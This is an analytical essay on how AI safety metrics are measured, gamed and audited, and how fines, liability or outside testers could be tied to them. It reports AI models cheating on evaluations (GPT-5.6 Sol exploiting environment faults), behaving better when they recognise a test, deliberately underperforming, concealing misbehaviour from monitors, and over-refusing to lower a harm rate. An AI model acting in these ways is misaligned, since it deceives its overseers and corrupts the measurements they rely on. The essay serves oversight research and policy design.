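A model that fails three times in every 1,000 requests has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-request test without a failure. If people sent it a million such requests a month, it would comply with about 3,000 of them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, Tarnbrook would need about 300,000 requests without a failure.

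The test is even weaker evidence if the requests are not independent. If Tarnbrook wrote 50 requests and reworded each one 20 times, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the model always responded the same way to all 20 versions, the test would amount to only 50 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 6 per cent.

Some events that safety metrics count can be so rare that a small test would probably miss them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents working for it in August 2026 and found that its online monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At that rate, a test of 1,000 decisions would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including a blocked one. The block rate does not show how often agents misbehaved, because a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

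### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

An honest outside tester can also get very different results depending on how it counts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow, and it did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

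| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts 20 difficult tasks, completes eight properly, cheats on six and fails the other six. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

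METR normally counts cheating as a failure. This makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work as intended, but less sense when the concern is that a model will pursue a goal by forbidden means, because the ability to get round the rules can itself be dangerous. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour result and explained its method would be telling the truth, but readers would not know how much the result depended on that method.

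METR published all three estimates but said none was robust. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so even an outside evaluator depended partly on the developer's own numbers. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research.

### Models that recognise a test

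A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They trained models such as o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules before acting, and deceptive behaviour fell from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced scheming, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

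More recent work suggests that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge which were tests. Depending on the model, a random test was rated as more test-like than a random case of real use 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

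This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answered honestly, and they took their examples of real use from public collections that may not resemble any developer's actual traffic. However, they cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. They also report Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

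The size of the resulting error depends on how much a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 5 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 5, or 1 per cent. If it misclassifies 10 per cent of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in real use is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 per cent. A developer that accurately reported the measured rate would understate the real one by more than three-quarters.

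The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises its actions there have no consequences. A model may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)*, which describes eight experiments on 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition the researchers measured.

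Carmakers had to install a defeat device to make a car run cleaner during a test. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests than in normal use without anyone at the company intending it, so the gap is not necessarily distortion in the sense that applies to utilities. It becomes distortion if the developer trains the model on similar tests to improve its score, or knows about the problem and chooses tests that hide it. Punishing false statements would do little about an accidental gap, because the people who report the score believe it.

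### When a developer's model does the measuring

Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its AI research its models do. This matters for safety because AI systems that speed up research could become dangerous faster than people learn to control them. The company said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

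Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. A Claude model may overrate work done by Claude, or may judge a task differently from the researcher who supervised it. If Anthropic switched to a new model for the ratings, the index could change even if the work had not. Outsiders could check for these problems by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with third-party validation.

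Outsiders have already checked a related figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the published number was out of date rather than false.

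Rounding can also matter when a threshold is a round number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's work, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe that number accurately, but they give readers different impressions.

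METR's disagreements with Anthropic have mostly been about what the evidence shows. In May 2026, METR (2026) decided that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. That conclusion rested largely on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR reviewed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether the survey answers were genuine would have missed both problems.

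METR's readers cannot easily check its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

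The arrangement also gives developers some influence over the measurer. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for this work, but companies give it access and computing credits. A developer that disliked a review could refuse access the next time, much as Northvale Electric could decline to rehire a strict auditor. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Still, outsiders would know less without such arrangements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

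### When developers report bad news

Developers sometimes disclose things that make them look bad. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after its own safety tests. However, OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

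The shelved model is the strongest evidence here that internal tests can affect decisions, because postponing a release costs a company money. It does not show how accurate OpenAI's tests were for the models it did release. Anthropic's announcement also counts in the company's favour, but the breaches affected outsiders who might have discovered them anyway. A developer in that position has a reason to disclose first, as a firm does when its regulator reduces fines for those who confess.

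A report can be true and still come too late for the people who need it, as with the delay in telling Australia. Late reports also affect statistics, because the count for one quarter leaves out incidents that developers don't disclose until the next. The deadlines in state AI laws help only with the incidents those laws cover.

A developer that discloses three incidents may have found more, and the number it finds depends on how hard it looks. According to Raj, Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases. If people saw ten times as many, the company might find more incidents even if its agents behaved the same way.

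OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside the company and shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a developer able to catch these incidents would probably also catch more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower incident count could mean that a model is safer, that the developer is watching less closely, or that the model hides more of its misbehaviour.

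### What independent reruns would settle

An outside body could do for private safety tests what Epoch did for GPQA Diamond. It would choose published results at random and obtain the exact model version, tasks and settings under a confidentiality agreement. It would rerun each test twice, once exactly as the developer described it and once with better tools and more tries.

| What the outside body finds | Most likely explanation |
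|---|---|
| The exact repeat gives a clearly different score | The developer chose a favourable run, made a mistake or falsified the result |
| The exact repeat agrees, but the stronger test finds much more dangerous ability | The developer's test was too weak |
| Both tests agree with the published score | The score is reproducible, though it may not predict behaviour in real use |

Having an outside body repeat developers' tests would show more about the industry than about any single score. If the developer's result and the repeat each have an independent standard error of 2.5 points, their difference has a standard error of about 3.5, so a single result would have to be wrong by roughly 7 points to stand out. Averaging the differences for 50 results would reduce the standard error to about 0.5. An average bias of 1.5 points, about half the gain from choosing the best of five runs, would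 then probably show up. The outside body would have to define in advance which direction is favourable for each test, or exaggerated safety and exaggerated skill could cancel out. It would also need to examine the largest gaps separately, since a few false reports could have little effect on the average.

Reruns would be less useful for very rare failures, because the outsider would also need hundreds of thousands of trials. They also can't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, since it may recognise the rerun as well. To check this, outsiders would have to compare test results with a random sample of real conversations, with users' identities removed, and apply the same definition of failure to both. They would also need to compare similar requests, because a safety test contains far more attempts to cause harm than ordinary use does.

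The results would help decide between the three views on self-measurement. If exact repeats mostly agreed with developers' scores and stronger tests found little additional dangerous ability, occasional audits might be enough. If exact repeats agreed but stronger tests found much more dangerous ability, fines for false reports would not address the main problem, and someone other than the developer would need to choose the test method. If neither the exact repeats nor the stronger tests predicted what happened in real use, basing payments on an outside tester's score would be no safer than basing them on the developer's own.

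## How payments or penalties on AI safety metrics could be designed

Supporters of audits would let AI developers keep testing their own models, but would fine them heavily for false statements and protect employees who expose such statements. People who distrust strong incentives would not tie money to test scores, and would rely on fixed duties and liability for harm instead. Supporters of outside measurement would allow money to be tied to safety results, but only if the developer neither produces the results nor controls whoever does.

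### How large a fine for a false report must be

Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, now has annual revenue of $65 billion. Its tests show that a new model needs extra safeguards, which would delay the release by a month and cost 5 per cent of that month's revenue. A false report that avoided the delay would therefore save Tarnbrook about $270 million.

Suppose the detection probability is one half. If Tarnbrook must repay its gain when caught, the fine must at least equal the gain. If it keeps the gain, as it could under the penalty clauses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the fine must be about $540 million. The table shows the detection probability needed with smaller and larger fines.

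| Fine | Amount | Detection probability needed if Tarnbrook repays its gain | If it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | 99.6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | 90% | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 43% | 74% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 12% | 14% |

The daily penalty comes from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would charge up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. If Tarnbrook also repaid its gain, a lie would have to continue for about nine months before the penalty was large enough. Tarnbrook could also argue that it made the false statement only once, when it published the report, and so owes $1 million. Congress could prevent this by specifying that a false report remains a violation until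 the developer corrects it. But a developer that confessed after 200 days might then owe $200 million, so the law would have to waive most of the penalty for anyone who came forward before an investigation began.

A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the European maximum, is easily large enough here, but it would be too small if the stakes were higher. If the safeguards delayed the model by three months and cost a fifth of Tarnbrook's revenue in that time, a false report would be worth $3.25 billion, more than the fine. A penalty that rises with the gain avoids this problem. If Tarnbrook had to repay the gain and pay a fine of the same amount, a false report would have no expected profit at a detection probability of one half, however large the gain, although a court would have to estimate what the delay would have cost.

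Whistleblowers can raise the detection probability. If audits would expose one lie in five, employees would have to report three in eight of all lies, independently of the audits, to bring the total to one half. That may be achievable for a safety test, because the people who ran it know which runs the company left out. Federal law still lacks specific protections for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025 and had not had a drafting session by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the broader draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have protected employees who report problems. Its sponsors then split the draft into several bills, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER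 Act lists no section on whistleblowers.

Another proposal would make executives personally responsible. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants them to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill. An executive who doesn't know a number is false can certify it without committing perjury, so the people who ran each test would probably have to sign too.

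The FRONTIER Act bans false numbers and also forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model. The second rule might cover a developer that ran a hacking test five times and published only the lowest score. Such a violation would be easier to prove if developers had to register the number of runs and tries before testing began.

### Duties and liability instead of a price on scores

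The second approach penalizes a developer for failing to do something an inspector can observe, such as keeping test records, reporting an incident on time or admitting an evaluator. A high score on a hacking test is not itself penalized, so the developer has less reason to weaken the test.

But a bad score can still cost money if it leads to restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Tarnbrook's revenue is about $178 million a day, so suspending a model that brought in more than about 5.6 per cent of it would cost the company more than the maximum penalty. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set the maximum at $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which would raise that share to about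 11 per cent. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful violations a crime, and executives may worry more about prosecution than about the daily penalty.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Earlier intervention would be safer, but it would attach more money to test results, giving developers more reason to distort them. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the government would intervene later. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a severe near-term risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

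Liability for harm doesn't require a score, because the developer pays for the damage that occurs. Suppose $50 million of safeguards would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected damage falls by $100 million, so a developer that could pay the full amount should buy the safeguards. A developer with only $2 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by $20 million, so it would save money on average by not buying them.

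Compulsory insurance could help with this, because an insurer that inspects Tarnbrook before setting its premium is an outside measurer. If the insurer bases the premium on Tarnbrook's own test scores, though, Tarnbrook again has a reason to distort them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from the most advanced developers, and that they settle quickly whether insurers may exclude those risks from ordinary policies.

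### Who would choose, pay and oversee the checker

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a detailed proposal for outside measurement. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They acknowledge that nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels.

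Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards, much as with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check, but their main recommendations do not choose one.

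The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and her pay could not depend on her findings. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce.

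The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough, so a developer could not satisfy the IVO merely by keeping modest promises. The IVO would propose its own tests and metrics when applying for a licence. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit bad news first. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But the standard is vague because the IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that.

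| Scheme | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who oversees the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's proposal | Not settled, but standard terms limit the developer's choice | Not settled | An "auditor of auditors" |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer | Department of Commerce |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No outside body |

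The AI Responsibility Accord is a one-page voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, a team to check them and an independent external auditor. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates may be embarrassed, but nobody can fine it under the accord.

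Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is also voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator can notice a test that never appears in a report. But a pledge gives the evaluator no legal right to see the records, publish findings or stay if the company withdraws the pledge. A payer that wanted to tie money to those findings would first need to have these rights written into a contract or law.

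Illinois has gone further than the accord by enacting SB 315, which will require independent audits from the start of 2027. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, these audits will have the same weakness as Gujarat's original pollution audits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, was meant to displace the Illinois law along with those of California and New York.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would reward developers for passing. If it saved Tarnbrook $100 million a year in expected damages, Tarnbrook would gladly pay more for a lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have had AI auditors enroll with a state agency that took reports of misconduct. California's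 two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so any bill from that session that did not become law will have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act was also unfinished. It was introduced on 23 July and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December possible, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 19 November, his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte and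 add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Any bill that has not passed by January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses of Congress.

### Objections to outside checkers, and replies

Auditors can only judge what they can see, and AI models may become harder to examine. Nat Purser of AVERI says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Companies also have good reason to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

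The FRONTIER Act would give checkers a right to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could still make the yearly auditor work on its premises and restrict her note-taking. An IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. A payer could go further and treat a refused request as a failed test, unless the developer showed a good reason for refusing. Without this rule, a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse the request than to let the checker find it.

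There may not be enough competent assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that the necessary evaluation methods, certified assessors and metrics for loss of control did not yet exist. It expected their development to take years and worried that Congress would displace state laws before a replacement was ready. AVERI called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date, but also asked Congress to keep state laws until a replacement was ready, according to Capitol Releases.

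The bill partly addresses this problem by starting the IVO requirement a year after the department first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. It would also let IVOs subcontract specialist work. Few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so the first IVOs would not have to serve the whole industry. If the requirement covered eight developers, they would need at least 16 reports a year. One good IVO might be able to produce them all, but developers would then have no choice of IVO, and the government would hesitate to revoke the only IVO's licence.

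**Capture.** Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance services, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Fathom relies on competition between IVOs and on the government's power to revoke an IVO's licence when its work proves unreliable. Competition could encourage better tests, but a developer that chooses its own IVO might prefer one with easier tests.

The department would learn more about which IVOs are lenient by repeating some of each IVO's tests than by waiting for disasters. Suppose models checked by a strict IVO have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and those checked by a lenient one have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the lenient IVO would still have an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 90 per cent for the strict one.

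The FRONTIER Act would limit what a dishonest IVO could lose by making it immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters could reasonably argue that few organisations would apply for a licence without immunity, because a small one could never insure itself against a $10 billion disaster. But immunity leaves the licence as the main thing an IVO could lose. If a false report is worth $270 million to Tarnbrook and has a one-in-two chance of exposure, penalties on Tarnbrook and the IVO must total at least $270 million, on top of repayment, to deter it. An IVO that expected to earn $10 million a year for ten years would lose at most $100 million with its licence, so Tarnbrook would have to face at least $170 million in penalties.

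An IVO could keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This encourages strictness, but it may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of warnings. The best available remedy for capture is the one that worked in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and had their work rechecked. The FRONTIER Act already has licensing and fees, so these measures would not require an entirely new system.

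**Cost.** If a thorough assessment cost $20 million a year, Tarnbrook would spend 0.03 per cent of its revenue on it. A developer just above the $5 billion threshold, which applies to three years' revenue, would spend about 1.2 per cent. Delay could cost more than the assessment. At $270 million a month, a three-day delay would cost Tarnbrook $27 million. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids such delays by having the IVO assess the company continuously instead of making each release wait for its approval. However, a dangerous model may already be in use when the IVO finds the problem.

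Overlapping state rules could multiply the cost of audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so it doesn't estimate the cost of audits. A state could reduce duplication more simply by accepting audits done for other states to the same standard.

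### One contract written three ways

Suppose a US federal health agency hires Tarnbrook to run an assistant that answers patients' questions. The agency expects 10 million conversations a year and wants few harmful answers, such as advice to stop taking insulin. It offers $20 million plus a bonus of $200,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point the rate of harmful answers falls below 0.30 per cent, with the bonus capped at $4 million.

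The true rate is 0.25 per cent, which earns a bonus of $1 million. Reporting 0.10 per cent would earn $4 million, so Tarnbrook could gain up to $3 million by distorting the rate. It could leave out difficult conversations or classify harmful answers as merely incomplete. It could also lower the rate without entering a false figure, by having the software start a new "conversation" after every few answers. If that doubled the number of conversations without changing the number that contained a harmful answer, the rate would fall to 0.125 per cent and the bonus would rise to $3.5 million.

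**Audits and fines.** In the first version, Tarnbrook grades a random sample of conversations and reports the rate of harmful answers. The agency then rechecks 10,000 random conversations, at $2 each. It should find about 10 with harmful answers if the true rate is 0.10 per cent, and about 25 if it is 0.25 per cent. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. Rechecking only 1,000 would be nearly useless, because the agency would expect to find one case at the lower rate and two or three at the higher.

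A gap between the two results does not prove a lie, since honest graders can disagree about what is harmful. If the agency could prove one lie in three, it would need a fine of at least $6 million on top of repayment. The federal False Claims Act could provide that, because it lets the government recover three times its loss, or $9 million here. The Act also gives a share of the money to a whistleblower who brings the case. A private hospital would find it harder to get this protection, since American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish one party instead of compensating the other. The hospital could still withhold the bonus until it finished its recheck.

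In the second version, the agency pays a flat $21 million. Tarnbrook must store every conversation, correct any known dangerous answer within two days, pass urgent questions to a nurse and compensate patients the assistant injures. It publishes the rate of harmful answers but earns no bonus for a low one.

Tarnbrook may still want to distort the rate to keep the contract. If the contract brings $5 million in profit a year, and publishing the true rate raises the chance of losing next year's renewal by 20 percentage points, a false report is worth $1 million on average. The agency could promise to ignore the rate when it decides on renewal, but it would then be ignoring evidence that patients were at risk.

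The incentive to improve is also weaker. At a rate of 0.25 per cent, the assistant gives harmful answers in 25,000 conversations a year. If one in 1,000 of these causes an injury costing $200,000, cutting the rate to 0.10 per cent would prevent 15 injuries and save patients $3 million. But if only one victim in five gets compensation, Tarnbrook would save just $600,000, so it would not make an improvement that cost $1 million. Giving patients a copy of their conversations would help, because Tarnbrook would otherwise hold the evidence they needed to sue.

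The third version restores the bonus but has an outside laboratory do the measuring. The agency chooses the laboratory by lot, pays it a fixed fee and gives it 50,000 random conversations from the agency's own servers. Grading them costs $100,000. The standard error is about 0.022 percentage points, so the bonus would typically be about $450,000 too high or too low. Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to behave well only when it recognizes a test.

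Tarnbrook can no longer change the number without the laboratory's help, but it can make the assistant refuse more questions. If this removed a third of the harmful answers, the report would be accurate and the bonus would rise by about $1.7 million, even though many patients would get no help. The laboratory should therefore count unnecessary refusals in the same sample, and the agency should deduct money for them. A bonus based on Tarnbrook's own measurements would need the same deduction.

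| | Audits and fines | Fixed duties and liability | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades the answers | Tarnbrook, with rechecks | Tarnbrook, for publication only | A laboratory the agency picks |
| Gain from reporting 0.10% instead of 0.25% | $3 million if nobody detects it | About $1 million on average, through renewal | None without the laboratory's help |
| Gain from truly reaching 0.10% | $3 million | About $600,000 in compensation, plus a better chance of renewal | $3 million |

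The third version is probably best for this agency, because the agency has its own copy of the conversations and checking them would cost a small fraction of the bonus. A small clinic that paid $20,000 a year for the same assistant could not justify spending $100,000 on grading. It would do better with a fixed price and clear duties.

### Which safety metrics could bear money now

A buyer could now attach a moderate bonus or penalty to the rate of harmful answers in one service, if the buyer keeps the records and chooses the sample. Harmful answers are common enough to count, and an outside grader can check them afterwards. Payments should not be based on the same rate measured in a developer's private test, because the developer chooses the requests and the model may detect that it is being tested.

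Payers could also base payments and penalties on the developer's conduct. An outsider can check whether Tarnbrook reported an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, tested the exact version it released, or repaired a known fault by the agreed date. Such facts are weaker evidence of whether a model is safe, but they are hard to distort if the developer has to keep dated records. A payer should set the penalty for missing records at least as high as the penalty for the misconduct those records might reveal.

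Outsiders could be paid for finding faults in safeguards. Tarnbrook might offer $50,000 to anyone who found a new way round its restrictions, with a neutral judge deciding whether the method worked. Each success is easy to demonstrate, and testers would gain by finding faults. Tarnbrook's fines should not depend on the number of successful claims, because the company would then have a reason to offer a smaller reward and attract fewer testers.

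The regulator should not yet penalize developers for the number of safety incidents they report. If each reported incident cost Tarnbrook $1 million, the developer could save money by monitoring its models less closely. The regulator should instead penalize late or missing reports and leave compensation for any harm to the courts. Once outsiders can search a random sample of the developer's records for unreported incidents, the regulator could consider a charge for serious incidents.

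Scores for dangerous abilities are the least suitable basis for payments or penalties, because fining developers for high scores would reward them for using weak tests. A high score can reasonably trigger a duty to add safeguards, but the regulator should then have someone other than the developer choose and run the test. Measures of how much AI research a company's own models do have the same problem if a high figure would bring new restrictions. Researchers also do not yet agree on how to calculate these measures.
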